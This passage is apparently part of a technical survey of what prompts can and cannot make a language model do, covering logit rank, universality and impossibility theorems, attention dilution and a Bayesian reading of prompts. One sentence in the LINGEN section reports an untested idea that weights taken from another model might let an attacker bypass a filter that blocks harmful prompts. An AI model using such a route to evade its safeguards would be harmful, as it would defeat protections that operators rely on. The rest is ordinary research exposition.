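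If the exponent is above 0.5, the sum of the squared singular values stays finite however large the table grows, so a fixed rank achieves a given relative error at every size. If it is below 0.5, the necessary rank grows in proportion to the table. The measured exponent stayed about the same in tables with up to 16 times fewer entries, and Golowich and colleagues expect it to persist in tables too large to compute. The untrained model's exponent is on the other side of 0.5, so the structure seems to come from training rather than from the architecture. The linear relations among histories also largely held when the researchers shuffled the tokens of the futures into nonsense, and they overlapped between different trained models.

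When the exponent is just above 0.5, the error still falls very slowly as the rank r grows. At 0.561, the value for OLMo-1b, the relative error falls as r^−0.061, so halving it takes about 86,000 times the rank. Mehrotra, Saberi and Velegkas (2026), in *ReFoRM Reading Group*, a set of Stanford seminar slides, state that a constant number of singular values captures 99% of such a table. Under the fitted power law, that constant would be around 10^16, even if 99% refers to the squared size. The largest singular value doesn't follow the law and may account for much of the table, so the true figure could be far smaller. "Low rank" therefore describes how the error scales and gives little indication of how many numbers would describe a prompt accurately.

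### Generating a response from other prompts

If the rows are nearly dependent, a weighted sum of other rows should approximate the row of a target prompt. Golowich and colleagues used this to generate text with a procedure called LINGEN. They fitted a weight for each of 40,000 histories so that the weighted sum of their rows matched the target prompt's row on 10,000 futures. To write a continuation, they appended the continuation so far to each of the 40,000 histories and collected the next-token logits. They then summed the logits using the fitted weights, applied the softmax and sampled a token. They generated 15 tokens this way.

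When the target was the start of an encyclopedia entry about an Oklahoma radio station, the procedure continued with "owned by KFBL Radio and is currently simulcasting KXLP". Over 50 targets, the KL divergence between LINGEN and OLMo-1b's own continuation, summed over the 15 tokens, averaged 2.85. An earlier training checkpoint of the same model scored 6.46. When the researchers fitted the weights only to the token directly after each history, the total was 10.79. The first token was good, but the text soon got worse, so the relations between rows contain information about longer continuations that the one-token table lacks. With histories and futures made of shuffled tokens, the full procedure still scored 4.95.

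A KL divergence of 2.85 guarantees only that the total variation distance between the two distributions over 15-token texts is below about 0.97. LINGEN captures much of each next-token distribution, but it may not reproduce the distribution over whole responses.

Fitting the weights also requires querying the target prompt followed by each future. Only the generation step avoids that prompt. Golowich and colleagues suggest that a different model could supply the weights, which might let an attacker bypass a filter that blocks harmful prompts, but they did not test this.

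LINGEN also uses more than a prompt. A program outside the model adds logits from 40,000 separate queries, some with negative weights, and there may be no single prompt that produces the resulting distribution. Like Yang's averaging of hidden vectors, adding logits before the softmax still keeps each next-token distribution within the one-token limit.

### What low rank would mean for a prompter

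If the large table had rank exactly r, then r numbers would summarise everything about a prompt that affects the response, however long the response. Golowich and colleagues prove that such a model is equivalent to a simple network that keeps a state of r numbers, initially set by the prompt. At each step, the network computes the next-token logits as a linear function of the state, then multiplies the state by a matrix that depends on the token just written and its position.

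The possible response distributions would then have at most r degrees of freedom. So would the answer distributions, even though they no longer have to satisfy the linear equations once the probabilities of all routes to each answer are summed. If the number of possible answers exceeded r + 1, most answer distributions would be unreachable. A choice among five options, or a few hundred, could easily have too few answers for this limit to apply.

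Low rank restricts how responses vary from prompt to prompt, but each response distribution can still be complicated. If a model ignored its prompt, all its rows would be identical, so its rank would be at most 1 no matter what distribution over texts they described. Golowich and colleagues also show that rank 2 is enough for noisy parity, in which a string of random bits is followed by a final bit that usually indicates whether a secret subset of the random bits contains an odd number of 1s. Cryptographers generally assume that no efficient method can learn the secret subset from samples.

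Real models have low rank only approximately, and the approximation holds on average over ordinary text. An optimiser searching hard for a prompt tends to find strange ones, and a strange prompt's row could lie far from the common subspace. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that a transformer's table need not have low rank in the worst case. The measurements therefore make it plausible that ordinary prompts move the response distribution in relatively few directions, but they don't prove that any target is unreachable. A small subspace also doesn't make it much easier to find a prompt, because the available prompts are scattered points in it, and a point halfway between two of them may not correspond to any text.

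In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) proved that an efficient algorithm can learn a close copy of any model with approximately low logit rank if it can query the model's logits. Instead of requiring exact low rank, they used the average error of a low-rank approximation. The theorem requires this error to fall as a high power of the rank. In OLMo2-1b, they measured a fall of only about r^−0.1 for ranks r from 5 to 500, so halving the error requires roughly a thousand times the rank. They acknowledge that the theorem's conditions are much stronger than their measurements support. A simplified version of the algorithm, using rank 4,000, did copy a very small story-writing model well enough to produce readable sentences.

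Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence about prompts in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. They assume that a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, acts on the log-probabilities of all responses approximately as one vector. To test this, they measured how much a system prompt asking for answers in Spanish favoured the preferred response in each example of an ordinary training set. They then trained another model on the highest-scoring examples. That model answered in Spanish without a system prompt, although the selected examples were all in English, according to the lecture notes by Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*.

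The result fits the idea that a system prompt shifts many unrelated responses in a common direction. It is weaker evidence about how many such directions there are. Syla and Li conclude that all effects of system prompts lie approximately in a subspace of about 10,000 dimensions. But the tables in which Golowich and colleagues measured the singular values had only about 10,000 rows, so their rank could not exceed that number. Even if the figure is right, 10,000 dimensions leave ample room for most distributions a user would request.

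### A number before its factors

The order in which a model writes creates another limit, unrelated to rank. Suppose a user asks for two different random primes with k digits each, the smaller one first, followed by their product. An efficient program can write this from left to right. To choose each digit of a prime, it randomly completes the digits written so far until the completed number passes a primality test, then writes the next digit of that number. At the end it multiplies the two primes.

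If the user instead wants the product before the primes, as in "8633, 89, 97", the same triples must occur with the same probabilities, but the model has to write 8633 first and then find 89 and 97. A model could memorise all 210 such products of two-digit primes. With long primes, anyone could use a model that succeeded to factor a semiprime (a product of two primes), by presenting that number as the text already written and reading the factors from the continuation.

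A model might try to cheat by choosing products that it happens to know how to factor. To see how little this helps, let N be the number of possible products. Write a(n) for the probability that the model writes the product n, and s(n) for the probability that it then writes the right factors. The target gives each correct triple probability 1/N, so

1 − TV = Σₙ min(1/N, a(n)·s(n)) ≤ Σₙ √(a(n)·s(n)/N) ≤ √δ

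where δ is the average of s(n) over all N products. The first inequality holds because the smaller of two numbers never exceeds the square root of their product, and the second is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If the model can factor one product in a million on average, its distance from the target is at least 0.999. A prompt could include a list of ready-made factorisations, but there are more than 10^194 products of two 100-digit primes, so no list would cover a noticeable share.

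The argument assumes that no efficient program can factor more than a negligible share of large semiprimes. As of December 2026, nobody has published a factoring method for ordinary computers whose running time grows only as a power of the number of digits. Nobody has proved that such a method is impossible, and a proof would also settle the open question of whether P equals NP. A large enough quantum computer could factor efficiently using Shor's algorithm of 1994, but language models run on ordinary hardware. If someone found a fast method for ordinary computers, any other function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse could replace multiplication in the argument. The result is about what happens as the number of digits grows, so it doesn't give the length at which a particular model starts to fail.

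Letting the model reason before it answers removes the obstacle. It can write the two primes in its reasoning, multiply them, and then give the product and the factors in the requested order. Each pair of primes is one intermediate text z, and the answer is almost certain once the model has written z. The answer distribution is again a sum, here over the possible values of z. A prompt can produce it by asking for the primes first, provided that the caller counts only the final triple. The model may still draw the primes unevenly, since models often choose badly when they have to supply their own randomness.

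Games raise the same problem over several turns. In Twenty Questions, a model that has not written down an object must answer each question as if it had picked one at random from everything consistent with its earlier answers. Cleverly chosen questions can make this as hard as reversing a cryptographic function. If the model names the object in a hidden note, every answer is easy, as long as the software keeps the note available in later turns. Without a hidden place to write, a prompt can only tell the model to write the object openly, which spoils the game.

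The rearrangement works because the model chooses the primes itself. If the user supplies the semiprime and asks for its factors, the model has to factor the number no matter what order it writes in.

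## What do the theorems about prompting a fixed model prove?

Some theorems show that a prompt can make a fixed transformer compute almost any function. Others show that no prompt can make a fixed transformer reproduce a dataset of two examples. These results don't contradict each other, because they concern different models, prompts and lengths of text. They depend little on the output layer and mainly on how many prompts there are, how much a prompt conveys, and how attention mixes the prompt with the rest of the text.

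### Counting prompts

Because the vocabulary is finite, all hard prompts fit on one numbered list, with the one-token prompts first, then the two-token prompts, and so on. A fixed model and sampler turn each prompt into one distribution, so the distributions that prompting can produce also fit on a list. There are too many possible targets to list, because even with only two answers, A and B, the probability of A can be any real number from 0 to 1. A target picked uniformly at random from that range is on the list with probability zero.

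This holds for every model and for prompts of any length, but only for exact targets. If the user accepts a small error, the argument doesn't rule out any target. Fractions, like prompts, can be put on a numbered list, yet there is a fraction as close as anyone likes to any given number.

A counting argument proves more once the tolerance and maximum prompt length are fixed. Suppose a user wants to set each of the 4,096 degrees of freedom of a next-token distribution to any of 100 levels. Picking out one of the 100^4,096 points on this grid takes 4,096 × log₂ 100, or about 27,200 bits. One token from a vocabulary of 128,000 conveys at most log₂ 128,000, or about 17 bits, so reaching every point requires a maximum prompt length of at least about 1,600 tokens. Prompts of at most 1,000 tokens can reach fewer than one point in 10^3,084.

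Covering the whole grid requires a prompt length of at least 1,600 tokens, and possibly far more, because a model can turn many different prompts into nearly the same distribution. This bound doesn't apply to individual targets, some of which may need only a single word. Most users also need to control far fewer dimensions. For example, there are about 4.6 million ways to divide 100 percentage points among five answers, so specifying one takes about 22 bits, which fits in two tokens.

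Getting a model to produce an exact text is harder. After any given prompt, at most two texts can each have a probability of one half or more. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of count to prove that, for every model, there are long answers that much shorter prompts cannot elicit. With a vocabulary of 128,000, prompts of up to 990 tokens can give a probability of one half to fewer than one in 10^50 of the texts that are 1,000 tokens long. File compression has the same limit. It seldom matters in either case, because almost all of those texts are gibberish that nobody would want.

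### When the prompt conveys too little

Users may convey far less than 17 bits per token. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a patient who describes pain to a language model. The true severity θ lies anywhere between 0 and 1, and the ideal output is a normal distribution centred on θ with variance σ². The patient reports only a whole number from 1 to 10. Each report covers an interval of severities of width 0.1, so the model does best by centring its output on the middle of that interval. The squared error then averages 0.1²/12. For two normal distributions with the same variance, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ², so the average divergence is at least 1/(2400σ²). No model or amount of training data can reduce this minimum. It is about 0.04 nats if σ is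 0.1, which hardly matters, but about 4.2 nats if σ is 0.01.

Their first theorem generalises the example. Suppose that with probability α the user's task is one of K tasks, all equally likely. The ideal outputs for these tasks differ so much that, for any single output and any two of the tasks, the two KL divergences average at least δ. Let B be the information about the task that survives both the user's wording and any rewriting inside the system. Then

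average KL divergence ≥ αδ · max(0, 1 − (B + log 2)/log K)

The proof uses the model's output to guess which of the K tasks the user wanted. For any output, at most one task can have a divergence below δ, because the average divergence of two such tasks would also be below δ. That task is the guess, and whenever it is wrong, the divergence for the task the user wanted is at least δ. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, anyone who guesses among K equally likely options with only B of information is wrong with probability at least 1 − (B + log 2)/log K.

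If the K tasks are the points of the 4,096-dimensional grid and the prompts have 800 tokens, B is at most about half of log K, and the average divergence is at least about half of δ. But δ is tiny for neighbouring points on such a fine grid.

Mguni and colleagues conclude that language models are not universal problem solvers through prompting alone. The theorem supports this only where B is actually small. The patient could write 0.637 instead of 7, which would narrow the interval from 0.1 to 0.001 and lower the bound by a factor of 10,000. A patient who can't judge pain that finely lacks knowledge, and a richer language wouldn't help. A user who knows the target distribution can write it down, and the theorem then rules out nothing until the description no longer fits in the prompt. Whether the model follows the written numbers is a separate question.

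Their second theorem covers systems whose outputs stay within a permitted set, for example because of safety training. If a clinician needs the system to give a probability of 0.9 that a case is urgent, and it never gives more than 0.6, the KL divergence is at least about 0.23 nats for every prompt. This bound follows almost directly from the definition of the permitted set. Showing that a particular model has such a cap would be harder.

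### Models that a prompt can steer anywhere

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, consider continuous functions that turn a sequence of m vectors, with entries between 0 and 1, into another such sequence. All the functions share a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. The paper proves that, for any error ε, a single transformer can approximate every function in this class to within ε, averaged over the inputs, if it is given a suitable soft prompt for each function. The same prompt length works for all of them.

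The proof uses a transformer built for the purpose, which amounts to an enormous lookup table. If each entry of the input and output can take only a limited number of values, there are finitely many functions from inputs to outputs, so each can be given a number. The prompt contains the number of the wanted function, and the transformer looks up what that function returns for the given input. With one entry and ten possible values, there are 10 inputs and 10^10 functions, so ten digits in the prompt select one. With two entries, there are 100 inputs and 10^200 functions, so the prompt needs 200 digits. The prompt vectors all come from a finite grid, so hard prompts would work just as well if the vocabulary had a token for each vector on the grid.

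*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves a similar result for a much smaller model, again with soft prompts. It shows that a single attention head is enough and bounds the prompt length needed for a given accuracy. Despite the title, the proof relies on specially chosen weights. Hsu and Lai (2026) point out in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that nothing guarantees training would find the weights such results rely on.

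*Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (Qiu et al., 2025) constructs one transformer of fixed size that can compute any computable function when given a suitable hard prompt. The prompt acts as a program, and the text the model writes before its answer acts as working memory. The model runs at temperature 0, so each request has only one response. If it could also write fair random bits on demand, the result would extend to answer distributions, because a program with random bits can sample from any distribution whose probabilities it can compute.

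Hsu and Lai did away with specially chosen weights. Their transformer has one attention layer, its weights are random numbers, and nobody has trained it. With probability 1, these weights allow soft prompts to approximate every function in a broad class. Suppose f takes a point x and returns a number. A classical way to estimate f(x) from n examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) is to average the y values, with more weight on examples close to x:

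f(x) ≈ Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−|x − xᵢ|²/2h²)

The constant h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. An attention layer also computes an average with exponential weights, so a prompt can make it imitate this formula. Each example gets its own prompt vector, which must give the layer the right score for every x and contribute yᵢ to the average. These requirements are linear equations, and random weights almost surely make them solvable. The input also attends to itself, which adds an unwanted term, but raising the scores of all the prompt vectors by the same amount makes that term as small as desired.

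The approximation improves slowly when x has many dimensions. For functions with a bounded slope, the expected squared error falls roughly as n^(−2/(2+D)), where n is the number of prompt vectors and D is the dimension of the space x lies in. Halving the error takes 4 times as many prompt vectors when D is 2 and 64 times as many when D is 10. The prompt vectors must also get longer as the error shrinks. Most current transformers rescale every vector before each attention layer, which removes differences in length, so the construction doesn't carry over to them directly.

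An untrained model is enough here because the prompt contains the whole function as a table of examples, and the model only averages the entries. The function also returns a number rather than a next-token distribution. The softmax bottleneck would limit which distributions the model could produce, however well the prompt controlled the layers below.

### What a prompt cannot do to attention

For each position in a text, an attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors from that position and the earlier ones. The weights are the softmax of a set of scores. Suppose that, without a prompt, the last token of a query gives the weights a₁, …, aₙ to the query's n tokens. A prompt placed in front then attracts a share s of the total weight. In the first layer it does not change the scores within the query (assuming that they depend only on relative positions, as in most current models).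 The weights within the query therefore all shrink by the same factor, to (1 − s)a₁, …, (1 − s)aₙ, and

output with prompt = (1 − s) · (output without prompt) + s · (weighted average over the prompt)

Petrov, Torr and Bibi described this restriction in an earlier paper, *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023). If the last word of a query puts twice as much attention on the third word as on the fifth, no prompt, not even a soft one, can change that ratio in the first layer, though changing the model's weights could. In later layers the ratio can shift, because by then the prompt has altered the vectors at the query's positions. The restriction makes it harder for a prompt to induce new attention patterns in a deep model but doesn't rule them out.

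Wang and colleagues construct simple datasets that no soft prompt of any length can make a given one-layer transformer reproduce. Two examples are enough if both inputs end in the same token, because that token's weighted average over the prompt is then the same point p in both cases. Let a and b be the attention outputs for the two inputs without a prompt. Adding a prompt moves the first output to a point on the line segment from a to p, and the second to a point on the segment from b to p. If the dataset requires the outputs a′ and b′, then p must lie on both the ray from a through a′ and the ray from b through b′. In three or more dimensions, two rays usually don't meet, in which case no p works. The layer then transforms each position separately, which complicates the condition but does not remove the problem.

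Hard prompts therefore fail on these datasets too. Wang and colleagues also prove that, in a one-layer model, the number of adjustable entries in a soft prompt must grow at least in proportion to the number of examples it has to fit. For deeper models, they give conditions under which a prompt can fit data only from invertible functions, which never send two different inputs to the same output.

### How a long text drowns a query

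Yu and colleagues prove limits for hard prompts in transformers of any depth by bounding the attention a query can receive in a long text. Because every token has a fixed vector, all attention scores in a model with fixed weights lie within some range, from −S to S. In a text of n tokens, no token can therefore have an attention weight above e^(2S)/n. A query of k tokens gets at most k·e^(2S)/n of the attention, which goes to zero as the text around it grows.

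The proof works upwards through the layers, comparing two texts that differ only in the query, with a long stretch of identical text before and after it. Far beyond the query, the first layer's outputs are nearly the same in both texts because the query has so little weight. The second layer averages vectors that are nearly the same in both texts, except for a few close to the query, so the difference still shrinks as the text gets longer, though with a larger constant. After the last layer, the two texts lead to nearly the same next-token distribution.

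From this they derive that hard prompts are incomplete: for some queries, no transformer can give every possible set of answers, even if the user may choose a new prompt for each set. The proof uses two queries of equal length whose required answers share a long opening y and differ only in the last token, which is σ₁ for one query and σ₂ for the other. A single prompt must serve both queries. There are only finitely many prompts of up to N tokens, and each makes only finitely many answers probable, so some y is improbable under all of them. A longer prompt doesn't help, because the query then has little effect on the last token, and the probabilities of σ₁ after one query and σ₂ after the other add up to at most about 1.1. Their product is therefore at most about 0.55², so the average loss is at least about −ln 0.55, or 0.6 nats.

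Dilution also affects a short prompt in front of a long answer. Yu and colleagues prove that if the prompt's length grows more slowly than the answer's, the average loss per token with the prompt approaches the average loss without it. They take this to mean that short prompts do little for long tasks, but the theorem compares the two losses on the same answer, with all its earlier tokens given. After 1,000 Spanish words, a model will probably continue in Spanish with or without the prompt "Answer in Spanish", so the prompt may hardly change the average loss on a long Spanish answer. Without the prompt, however, the model might never have started in Spanish. A small change in average loss can also correspond to a huge change in the probability of the whole answer. A difference of 0.01 nats per token over 10,000 tokens adds up to 100 nats, which is a factor of more than 10^43.

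If two queries have the same length and the same last token, a long enough prompt makes the model assign any given answer almost the same probability after both. With N such queries, each with a different correct answer, the average loss is therefore at least about ln N. A model could get a loss of ln N by ignoring the query and spreading its probability evenly over the N answers.

### Do these lengths occur in practice?

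The theorems about dilution guarantee only that some sufficient length exists. The proof for long prompts requires a prompt length greater than C·(q + r)²/ε, where q and r are the lengths of the query and the answer, ε is the tolerated difference in loss and C is a constant of the model. If q + r = 1,000, ε = 0.1 nats and C = 1, this is 10 million tokens. C is likely to be extremely large for a deep model, because it contains factors such as e^(2S) that multiply from layer to layer.

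Whether dilution matters depends on the size of S. If S is 10, then e^(2S) is about 500 million, and in a text of a million tokens the bound on a single token's weight is about 500. No weight can exceed 1, so the bound excludes nothing. A token whose score is 20 above all the others then gets 99.8% of the attention, so a model can pick a query out of a million tokens if training has given it scores that far apart. But with scores between −1 and 1, a 20-token query in a text of 10,000 tokens would get at most 1.5% of the attention in each layer.

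Yu and colleagues also ran a small experiment with 90 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. They tested the models on each problem without a prompt, with a short instruction to give a strict step-by-step proof, with a hint that summarised that problem's solution, and with the hints for all 90 problems at once. The table shows how many problems each model solved at the first attempt.

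| | no prompt | short instruction | own hint | all 90 hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 12 | 12 | 42 | 30 |
| Qwen-14B | 19 | 19 | 72 | 61 |
| LLaMA-70B | 30 | 30 | 75 | 59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59 | 59 | 84 | 77 |

With the 89 irrelevant hints added, each model solved between 7 and 16 fewer problems. Every model still did much better with all the hints than with none, so the long prompt did not erase the question's influence. On the problems they lost, the models used ideas from the wrong hint, which is a failure to choose among hints and need not involve dilution. The short instruction changed nothing, as the theory would suggest, but it also contained no mathematics, whereas the hints revealed the main idea. Because content and length varied together, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

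### How hard it is to find a prompt

Finding a suitable prompt can be hard even when one exists. Yu and colleagues study the problem of deciding whether any prompt keeps a given transformer's loss on a set of queries and answers at or below a given maximum. The prompt's length can be at most a fixed power of the length of the answers. They prove that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed prompt quickly by running the model, but a fast general method for deciding whether one exists would also solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

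The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a search for a prompt. The puzzle has variables that can be true or false and conditions such as "z₁ or z₂ or not z₃", and the task is to decide whether all the conditions can hold at once. Yu and colleagues construct a vocabulary with a token for each variable and each condition. A prompt makes a variable true by repeating its token many times and false by leaving it out. One attention layer measures how often each token occurs. The next steps give a condition's token a high probability only if the variables in the prompt satisfy that condition. The required answer lists the condition tokens in order, and it can have a probability of one half only if the prompt encodes a solution to the puzzle.

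The problem remains NP-complete with a single query, and also at temperature 0. But the transformer is part of the problem's input, and the proof constructs a separate transformer to encode each puzzle, so the theorem doesn't show that the search is hard for any particular trained model. Yu and colleagues also note that it applies only to finding the best prompt overall, not to finding one that small changes can't improve.

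Unless P equals NP, no method can always solve the prompt problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-completeness alone doesn't show that the time must grow exponentially.

A prompt fitted to examples by a search may also do worse on new cases. Yu and colleagues prove that the number of examples must grow roughly in proportion to the prompt's length to ensure that success on them carries over for every model and every kind of data. For prompts of up to 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, their formula gives about 960,000 examples to keep the gap between performance on the examples and on new cases to at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. A cruder standard argument, which adds up the chance of a misleading result over all possible prompts, gives about 59,000. Both figures cover a search through every such prompt.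 Comparing 5,000 prompts fixed in advance takes about 600 examples.

### Why the theorems do not contradict each other

The positive and negative theorems differ in when they fix the model. Yu and colleagues prove a positive theorem in which the queries and a maximum answer length are set first. They show that there is then a transformer that hard prompts can steer to any set of answers up to that length. The prompt is about as long as all the answers together, and the transformer has memorised which answers belong to which prompt. If the answers can grow without limit after the transformer is fixed, their incompleteness theorem applies. Both theorems are about hard prompts, so the difference between hard and soft prompts can't fully explain why some results are positive and others negative.

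The transformer of Qiu and colleagues handles texts of any length with hard prompts. Yu and colleagues point out that it resembles an earlier construction by Pérez and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues say uses hard attention. With hard attention, a position takes information only from the earlier positions with the highest score instead of averaging over all of them, so a longer text doesn't dilute that information. The transformer of Qiu and colleagues also writes intermediate steps before its answer, whereas the tasks in the incompleteness theorem require the answer straight after the query.

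Soft prompts can avoid dilution because their vectors can be arbitrarily large, so attention scores have no fixed range. Hsu and Lai rely on this. Their query is a single token, the last one in the text, and it determines how attention is divided among the prompt vectors, so the output can depend on the query even though the query gives almost no weight to itself. Their method would fail on two-token queries that end in the same token, as in the two-example dataset of Wang and colleagues, because it suppresses the only part of the attention average in which the queries differ.

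Most of the negative theorems describe a different situation from that of a user who wants 70% A and 30% B from a single request. The incompleteness theorem and the two-example dataset both require one prompt to work for several queries, while this user can write a prompt for just one. The counting argument allows a close approximation of the 70/30 split, and the output layer normally does too. But the positive theorems don't guarantee that a suitable prompt exists for a model trained on text, because they cover models with specially constructed or random weights. Whether one exists depends on how training has taught the model to respond to prompts.

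## How does the training data decide which targets a prompt can reach?

During training, a language model learns to continue many kinds of text, and a prompt narrows down which kind it has to continue. After "Dear Sir or Madam", a formal letter is far more likely than a chat message, so formal words become more probable. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, develop this idea into a theory in which a prompt is evidence about where the text comes from. Under this theory, prompting can reach a target distribution only if some text would count as evidence for it, given the model's training data.

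### Prompts as evidence

Suppose that each training text comes from a source τ, which might be an author, a genre or a coin with a certain bias. Each source has a probability P(τ) of supplying the next text, known as its prior. The model receives the text without being told the source. The predictions with the lowest average log loss are then a weighted average over all the sources:

P(next token | text so far) = Σ_τ P(τ | text so far) · P(next token | τ, text so far)

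By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight P(τ | text so far) is proportional to the prior P(τ) times the probability that source τ would produce this text. Any other way of predicting has a higher average loss than the mixture weighted this way, so a flexible enough network that reaches the minimum loss must predict as the mixture does, although nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it.

If the sources are coins, a prompt can only change the weights on them. It can't add a source, because a source with a prior of zero keeps a weight of zero after every prompt. It can only reach weights that some string of flips would produce.

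Genewein and colleagues work this out for a predictor trained on coin flips, with a new coin for each sequence and every bias θ (the probability of heads) from 0 to 1 equally likely. A prompt is then a string of flips. After k heads in n flips, the posterior density of θ is proportional to θ^k(1 − θ)^(n−k), which is a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. Its mean, (k + 1)/(n + 2), is the predicted probability that the next flip is heads. Its variance is

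(k + 1)(n − k + 1) / ((n + 2)²(n + 3)) ≤ 1/(4(n + 3)) < 1/(4n)

The first inequality holds because k + 1 and n − k + 1 add up to n + 2, so their product is at most (n + 2)²/4. (The paper gets to 1/(4n) through an intermediate bound, k(n − k)/n³, which fails when every flip is the same, but the final bound is correct.)

The posterior therefore narrows as the prompt gets longer, whatever flips it contains. This helps a user who wants the model to behave like a coin with a bias of 0.2. A prompt of 98 flips with 19 heads gives a posterior mean of exactly 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.04, and longer prompts can bring the model as close to that coin as the user likes.

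### Half of one coin and half of another

Suppose half of the responses should look like flips of a 0.2 coin and the other half like flips of a 0.8 coin. The posterior would need two peaks. But the logarithm of θ^k(1 − θ)^(n−k) is a concave function of θ, meaning it never curves upwards. With a uniform prior, or any other prior whose logarithm is concave, the posterior therefore has a single peak after every prompt.

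No prompt can make the covariance between flips as large as the two-coin target requires. If a sequence comes from one coin of unknown bias θ, the covariance between any two of its flips equals the variance of θ. For the two-coin target, this is 0.3² = 0.09. Without a prompt, the uniform prior gives 1/12, or about 0.083, and a prompt of one or more flips lowers it to 1/16 or less.

This limit applies only to correlated sequences. The first flip of the two-coin target is heads half the time, and the model matches that exactly with an empty prompt, so a user who takes one flip from each response could not tell the model's output from the target. For two flips, the total variation distance between the empty prompt's output and the target is about 0.013. For 100 flips it is about 0.64, because a coin of random bias gives between 35 and 65 heads in 31% of sequences, whereas the two coins almost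 never do.

Which prompt comes closest to the target depends on the measure. A long prompt that turns the model into a 0.2 coin has a total variation distance of about 0.5 from the target, less than the empty prompt's. But it makes half of the target's sequences nearly impossible, so its KL divergence over 100 flips is about 41 nats, compared with 1.1 for the empty prompt.

Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026), in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, searched for the prompts with the lowest log loss, which also have the lowest KL divergence. For the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, the best prompt of up to 100 flips was the empty one. For coins of 0.4 and 0.6 it was 11 heads and 11 tails, and for coins of 1/3 and 2/3 it was 3 of each. In the last two cases, the posterior has the same mean and variance as the target, but it has one peak in the middle instead of two at the sides.

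Simulated survey respondents could run into the same problem. If half of a town agrees with nearly everything in a questionnaire and the other half with almost nothing, a predictor with a smooth, single-peaked prior would simulate mostly moderates. The user can avoid this by tossing a coin outside the model to choose which of two prompts to send. Wenliang and colleagues suggest a similar mixture of prompted predictors, each handling one bias.

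### Tuning prompts and tuning weights

To test the theory, Genewein and colleagues trained two small networks on sequences of 100 flips from coins of random bias. The networks were a transformer with a single attention layer and an LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary. They then tuned prompts or weights on sequences of 50 flips from each target and tested them on sequences of up to 200.

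For hard prompts, they tried all 64 strings of six flips. They also tuned soft prompts of six vectors, either at the network's two-number input or just after each token has become a vector of 128 numbers. Only soft prompts at the second location, where they are usually placed, reached the optimum for the single 0.2 coin, in both networks. The best string of six flips, one head and five tails, makes the ideal predictor start at 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.14, so later flips still shift the prediction. Inside the trained networks, the two main directions of variation in the activations tracked the number of flips and the ratio of heads to tails. A plausible explanation is that the soft prompt moved the activations to where a much longer string of flips would have taken them.

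No prompt reached the optimum for the two-coin mixture. Soft prompts improved on the untuned network, but lengthening them from 6 vectors to 25 brought only marginal gains. Tuning all the weights did reach the optimum. On the transformer, LoRA, which adds a small low-rank correction to the weight matrices, also reached it. On the LSTM, two methods that tune only the input or output layers did too. The solutions still worked beyond the 50 flips used for tuning.

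The theory does not cover soft prompts, because no source could have produced their vectors as evidence. Their failure here was observed only in two small networks, with one search method. Soft prompts did surprisingly well on an untrained transformer, coming fairly close to the two-coin optimum within the first 50 flips, though they got much worse after that. Hsu and Lai's theorem about random weights also suggests that an untrained transformer leaves soft prompts a lot of freedom. Training on random coins, more than the architecture, seems to have put the two-coin mixture out of reach.

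### Training data that would lift the limit

The single peak comes from the uniform prior, and different training data can produce more than one. Genewein and colleagues give the example of a model trained only on coins with biases of 1/3 and 2/3. Any prompt with as many heads as tails gives both coins equal weight. If training covers every bias except those between 1/3 and 2/3, a balanced prompt leaves one peak on each side of the gap.

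Even with such a prior, the user can't choose the proportions freely. Suppose a model has learned only two coins, in equal numbers, which land heads with probability 0.2 and 0.8. Each head in the prompt multiplies the odds of the 0.8 coin by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. The user can therefore give that coin a share of 50%, 80%, 94% and so on, or 20%, 6% and so on, but can't get a 70:30 mixture of the two coins.

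A model can have gaps in its prior just because it trained on few sources. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes two kinds of predictor that models learn when their training tasks are a sample from a larger family. One uses a prior over only the sampled tasks, and the other uses a prior over the whole family. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) recovers the posterior from trained models and finds that it moves from the first kind towards the second as the number of training tasks grows. A prompt might therefore get a model trained on a handful of coins to produce a two-coin mixture that a more broadly trained model can't. However, on prompts unlike anything in training, the posterior of a model trained on eight tasks matched neither kind.

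Another of Genewein and colleagues' constructions makes the prompt a program. Each training source starts with a string of bits that encodes a mixture of coins, then produces flips from that mixture. Once the prompt contains the program for "half 0.2, half 0.8", only one source fits, and the model produces exactly that mixture. Genewein and colleagues call this class of sources very artificial, which is true for coin flips, but ordinary training text contains code followed by its output and instructions followed by results. If a language model has learned from such text to carry out descriptions, then a description of the two-coin mixture is evidence for a source that produces it, and the single-peak argument no longer applies.

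A prompt can also show the mixture through examples. Suppose some training sources switch to a new coin at known points, with longer and longer stretches in between, and one of these sources always picks either the 0.2 or the 0.8 coin. A prompt with many stretches identifies this source. If the prompt ends at a switching point, the model starts the next stretch with even weights on the two coins. From one long run of flips, the model could only infer which coin is in use.

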